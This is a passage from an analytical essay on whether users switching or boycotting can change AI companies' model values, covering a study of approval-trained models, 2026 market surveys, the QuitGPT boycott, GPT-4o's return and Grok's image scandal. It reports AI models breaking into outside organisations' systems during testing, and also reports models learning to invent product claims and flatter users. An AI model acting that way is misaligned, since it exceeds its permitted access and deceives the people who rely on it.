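Some of these increases are small. The rise for Llama's sales pitches was smaller than the variation El and Zou found when they repeated the same check on the untrained model. The near tripling for Qwen on social media is much too large to dismiss as that kind of variation, but Llama became more accurate on the same task. With a different simulated audience, described only by facts such as age and income, misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods, which makes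 the trade-off look neater than it was.

El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and chose the trained Llama model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56%, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing, but not that the misleading claims were the reason.

The results of Collina and colleagues and of El and Zou depend on different assumptions about what the audience knows, so the second does not refute the first. Collina's doctor judges each model by what happens to her patients, so a model can win her over only by giving better advice. El and Zou's audience saw only the two messages. Shoppers couldn't read the product description, so they couldn't tell that the silicone was made up, and the made-up detail could only help the pitch.

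The competitors' goals also differ between the two studies. Collina's sponsors want the doctor to prescribe different drugs, so their biases can cancel out, while El and Zou's models all compete to be chosen, which gives them the same incentive to exaggerate. In addition, the seller rather than the reader chooses the model that writes a sales pitch, and a seller may be happy with a model that exaggerates. El and Zou's experiment is therefore better evidence of what training on approval does to a model than of how chatbot users would choose between providers.

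El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a false claim. Their simulation could test how much this matters. If the audience could read the product description before choosing, the model that invented the silicone should start to lose, and training on the audience's choices should make the pitches more accurate. If accuracy didn't improve, the problem would be what people want from a sales pitch, and more information wouldn't fix it.

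## Whether users who leave can change an AI model's values

A user who dislikes a chatbot's values can switch subscriptions within minutes. This pressures the company only if it loses enough customers to care and can tell that they left because of the model's values. Users tried to pressure AI companies several times in 2025 and 2026, and their clearest success was getting a company to bring back a model that critics had criticized for flattering users.

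### The American market in June 2026

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited them through an online panel and weighted their answers to match the ages and education of American AI users.

| | Main assistant | Used in the past month | Users whose work or school pays for their plan |
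|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT (OpenAI)** | 58% | 86% | 7% |
| **Gemini (Google)** | 25% | 77% | 6% |
| **Claude (Anthropic)** | 7% | 34% | 11% |
| **Copilot (Microsoft)** | 4% | 35% | 20% |
| **Grok (xAI)** | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Other measures of ChatGPT's share differ widely because they count different things. ChatGPT had 45.3% of daily US users of chatbot apps in January 2026, according to Kantrowitz's *New Data* (2026). EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) instead counts every visit to the websites and apps of six chatbots.

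The chatbot market is a good one by the standards of school choice, because a user in a small town can choose from the same chatbots as a user in New York, and none has a waiting list.

But people don't seem to choose an AI assistant mainly by how much they trust the company. Zou asked respondents to rank the providers they trusted most. Among the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, yet only 7% of all users had Claude as their main assistant. The people who know both may be unusual, and many others have never tried Claude.

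Users also know little about what they might object to. More than 80% of those surveyed were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant's provider used those conversations to train models. People who did know took more steps to protect their privacy, and this difference was larger than the one associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. A company's training policy is much easier to look up than a model's tendency to flatter, so users probably know even less about model values.

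Zou's respondents also chose between imaginary plans, and their choices implied that they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored content in answers. This suggests that a provider could profit from an honest model, at least when users know what they are getting. The plans stated whether answers were sponsored, but a model that quietly favoured an advertiser would come with no such label.

### What switching costs

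In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor conclude from a survey in late 2025 that switching costs are negligible, because 82% of respondents used at least two AI models. They recruited respondents mostly through Reddit and other technology communities, where people like to try new software. In Zou's broader sample, four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only 43% used different assistants for different tasks. Kantrowitz reports that 20% of chatbot users were using two or more apps at the end of 2025.

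People who use two chatbots may still find it hard to leave either one. A woman might look things up with Gemini while ChatGPT stores two years of conversations about her health, her job and her marriage. If she leaves ChatGPT, she has to tell its replacement all of this again. Leaving is hardest for people who have confided most in a model, and they may also be the people its values affect most.

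Companies that want to win customers have a reason to make switching easier. Lee (2026) mentions in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Anthropic released a feature for importing memories into Claude shortly before many ChatGPT users went looking for an alternative. ChatGPT lets users export their old conversations, but a file of them is less useful than an assistant that can already draw on them.

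An employee can't switch so easily. If the employer has a contract for Copilot, the employee may be allowed to use Claude at home but not to paste company documents into it. To switch from Copilot at work, the employee would have to leave the job or persuade a manager to buy something else.

### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT began in late January 2026, when a few dozen left-leaning young Americans started urging people to cancel ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to a fund supporting President Trump. The immigration agency ICE was also screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The organisers drew on the idea that cancellations could alarm the stock market and so pressure Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which summarises MIT Technology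 Review's reporting.

The campaign grew much larger at the end of February. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, but many users saw the deal as a betrayal.

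The organisers' figures are a poor measure of how many people left. By mid-February they reported 17,000 website sign-ups. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) cites their later, unverified claim of 700,000 pledges. By early March they claimed more than 2.5 million, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that this total included people who had only shared the campaign on social media.

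If all 700,000 people who pledged had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $14 million a month in revenue, or $168 million a year. The historian Rutger Bregman, whose appeal for the boycott appears in *Is now the time to Boycott Chat GPT?*, said OpenAI was already on track to lose $14 billion that year. By that figure, the boycott would have added about 1% to its losses.

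Lee's figures are better evidence, and they come from her employer, Sensor Tower, which measures app use. On 28 February, the number of Americans who deleted the ChatGPT app was 295% higher than the day before. The share of users who deleted it may still have been small. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes an app each day, a 295% increase makes it about four in 1,000.

Lee also reports that ChatGPT's American downloads fell by 13% that Saturday, which brought them roughly back to Thursday's level after a 14% rise on Friday. Daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but they were down only 2% from the previous week, so much of the fall may have been people using ChatGPT less at the weekend. On 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

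ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users by June, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026). In September it had an estimated 61 billion sessions, a record. It might have grown faster without the boycott, but OpenAI didn't have a shrinking business to rescue. Most of the fall in ChatGPT's share of app users, from 69.1% to 45.3%, happened in the year before QuitGPT began. The market grew by 152% that year, so a company could lose share while gaining users.

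Even if the boycott had cost OpenAI far more, it would have been a poor way to change ChatGPT's values. Most complaints were about whom OpenAI's leaders gave money to and whom the company sold to. The complaint about the Pentagon contract was more relevant to ChatGPT's values, because limits on military use help determine what a model will refuse. But OpenAI could have rewritten the contract without changing how ChatGPT answers an ordinary user. It could also have made ChatGPT more honest without satisfying the boycotters.

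Some people who left also disliked the model. Users complained that GPT-5.2, then the current version, flattered and lectured them. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, disliked its code and rambling answers, and cancelled when he learned of Brockman's donation. When a survey asked what OpenAI could have done to keep him, he wrote, "Don't support the fascist regime." A principal at Elm Street gets no such explanation when a student leaves, but OpenAI could not have learned from Stephen's answer that he also disliked the code and the rambling.

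### Winning back GPT-4o

Users had been much more successful in August 2025, when they wanted a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and removed older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including GPT-4o, whose flattery had embarrassed the company that spring. Many users were upset. One wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. The post received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

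OpenAI gave way within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in reply to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison 2025). By 12 August the model was available by default to everyone on a paid plan, VentureBeat reported.

The protesters had several advantages over QuitGPT. They all publicly asked for the same thing, and OpenAI already had the model they wanted. Many of them also paid for ChatGPT and could stop. Hirschman thought that complaints are more effective when the people making them could leave, and this episode fits that view. People on the free plan, who had no subscription to cancel, did not get GPT-4o back.

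It also resembles Friedman's case for letting minorities have what they want. People who liked GPT-4o could choose it from a menu while everyone else used GPT-5, just as families who wanted an orchestra could have one without taking football away from others.

Critics had accused GPT-4o, the model these customers wanted back, of telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering update in April, so the restored version was milder, and some users may have valued its style more than its praise. Still, a company that listens to customers will sometimes restore a trait that is bad for them.

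The victory was also temporary, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of messages about it arrived during a live podcast with Altman.

### Grok's users during its scandals

Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and is built into his social network, X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Around the end of that year, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs, including children, without their consent. The researcher Genevieve Oh found that it was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

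Grok's growth is evidence against the claim that users punish a model for its values. Its share of the American market rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December and 17.8% in January 2026, according to data in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). These figures could miss a brief fall after the July scandal, but any such fall didn't last. Sherwood News reported that Grok climbed from 44th to 4th place in Apple's app store during the outcry over the sexualized images. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason for Grok's growth, so we can't assume that most new users came for the images.

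Grok's app later lost users. Monthly downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Social Media Today. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that the app fell from second to fifth place among chatbot apps by daily users over the same months. But EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports that, according to a filing by SpaceX, which had bought xAI, monthly users of Grok's features rose from 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million at the end of March. The filing presumably counts people who use Grok inside X as well as those who have the app.

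Downloads peaked during the scandal and fell after X limited the images, so disgust isn't the most natural explanation for the fall, though some people may have left because of it. If people came for the feature and left when they could no longer use it, market pressure favored keeping the fault over correcting it. Rivals were also improving quickly, and the download figures can't separate these causes.

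### People who never chose the model

The women and children in Grok's pictures weren't using Grok, so they couldn't leave it. Suppose a subscription is $30 a month, and an image feature attracts 1,000 new subscribers but disgusts 200 existing ones into cancelling. The company gains $24,000 a month in revenue, however many people the feature humiliates, unless they or others on their behalf can make the company pay.

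Friedman's exception for neighbourhood effects applies here, because the harm falls on outsiders who cannot feasibly charge for it. A victim could try to sue, but the person who requested the picture may be anonymous or in another country, and the picture may have spread before any court hears the case. Someone who agrees with Friedman about vouchers can therefore consistently support a ban on such pictures. The exception gives much less support to rules about a chatbot's tone, which mostly affects the person who chose it.

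Other people use a model that somebody else picked. One in five Copilot users has a plan that an employer or school pays for. Pupils get whichever assistant their school has bought, so a parent who is unhappy with it would have to move the child to another school. A customer who types a question on a bank's website may not know which company trained the model that answers or what instructions the bank added.

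In each case, somebody chooses for the user, as parents do for children, but often with less reason to care about the user. The bank wants to keep its customers, but it also wants shorter calls and fewer refunds, so it could benefit from a model that politely discourages complaints.

People can also feel forced to use AI. In Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, a 20-year-old student in North Carolina says she has to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicts with her ethics. She can switch from ChatGPT to Claude, but that doesn't help if she objects to both.

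### When the rivals have the same problem

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models they were testing had got into outside organisations' computer systems. In Zou's survey, 91% of users had a main assistant made by one of these four companies. Most worried users who left one of them for another well-known chatbot, such as ChatGPT users moving to Claude or Claude users moving to Gemini, would have ended up with a company that had made a similar disclosure. Hirschman described how customers might circulate in this way among firms with the same fault.

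This fault is even harder for customers to correct than a bad textbook. It appeared in tests, so users could not have discovered it by chatting with the finished product and knew only what the companies and outside investigators told them. If one company looks hard for such incidents and publishes four, while a rival hardly looks and publishes none, users who count disclosures will move to the rival. Both companies will learn that looking less carefully attracts customers.

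The comparison with Hirschman's firms is imperfect. An AI company whose model breaks into somebody's systems may face lawsuits, angry governments and worried business partners, even if it gains as many customers as it loses. Those pressures could correct a fault that every provider shares, but they don't depend on ordinary users leaving.

### What moved the companies in 2026

X responded more quickly to governments than to customers over Grok's images. Authorities in Europe, India, Malaysia and Britain opened investigations, according to LexisNexis' *How Grok pushed deepfake “nudification” mainstream* (2026), and three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. X first restricted image generation to paying users and later stopped Grok's account on X from posting such pictures. Grok was gaining users at the time, so falling demand can't explain these changes.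 In February, however, Reuters found that the separate Grok chatbot would still make the images when asked.

A powerful government can also push a company in the opposite direction. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude, and it could both stop being a customer and punish Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that it threatened to end Anthropic's contract and label the company a national security risk. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology within six months. No consumer boycott could match an exit on this scale, yet Anthropic didn't drop the limits, at least at the time.

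Writtenly Hub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT* reports that more than 600 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. A skilled researcher is much harder to replace than a subscriber, so employees could have considerable power if they threatened to resign, though a letter is a weaker threat. OpenAI's contract contained similar limits, but Altman had initially sided with Anthropic, so we can't tell whether the letter made any difference.

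The companies' own checks revealed the break-ins during testing, as did outsiders, including organisations whose systems the models had entered. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Staff who can read a model's records and stop a training run have far better information than customers and can act at once. But they answer to the company, which can overrule them, as OpenAI did with the testers who doubted the update that made its model flatter users.

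Voters also had some success, though over data centres rather than model values. Axios cites a count of 48 data centre projects, worth more than $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. In one Missouri city, voters removed half the council over a $6 billion data centre, and the project was blocked. They could do this without giving up chatbots or knowing anything about how they behave.

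None of these episodes is a fair comparison of pressure from regulators and pressure from customers. Regulators could point to a clear harm on X, while QuitGPT's supporters had several complaints. An AI company may also respond to either group because it fears that the other will follow.

### The best case for leaving

The strongest evidence that consumers can influence an AI company's values comes from Anthropic, which gained customers. It lost a large government customer for keeping its limits, and then its app reached the top of Apple's American chart. Lee found that its in-app subscription revenue rose 28% one day and 25% the next. By June, the number of Americans paying for Claude had grown about 75% since January, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). New customers can make it less costly for a company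 to keep its values when somebody powerful presses it to abandon them.

The dispute explains only part of this growth. Emarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) notes that the steepest rise began in late January, and also credits new products and marketing. The customers who came because of the dispute had learned about Anthropic's public refusal from the news, and a public refusal is much easier to judge than a model's honesty.

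Consumers may also matter more to a company that is selling shares. Bregman argued that investors were watching OpenAI's subscriber numbers closely. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, reported in June that QuitGPT was still gaining attention as OpenAI considered a stock market listing. If investors took a small fall in subscriptions as a sign of larger losses to come, it might worry them more than the lost fees alone would.

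Among ordinary customers, businesses have the most power. Suppose a hospital group pays $30 a month for each of 20,000 staff, or $7.2 million a year. The provider would lose as much if 30,000 individuals cancelled $20 monthly subscriptions, but somebody would have to organise them, while the hospital group can leave with one decision. It can also test several models on thousands of old cases before it signs, ask the provider to explain bad results, and write its requirements into the contract.

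Businesses switch between AI providers. Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders in which Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers, and most organisations used several models at once. Their threats to leave are therefore credible, but the survey doesn't show that any of them switched because of a model's values.

A hospital's bargaining would help other users if the provider responded by retraining its main model to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis. Every user would then get a more honest model, just as better mathematics lessons at Elm Street would help the children of inattentive parents. Other users wouldn't benefit if the provider only added an instruction to the hospital's version.

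A hospital also has reason to want honest answers, since it may have to treat patients harmed by bad advice. An online shop with an equally large contract might want a model that doesn't mention a laptop's battery fault. The shop's bargaining power would then work against its shoppers, who never see the contract and can take their business away only from the shop, not from the AI developer.
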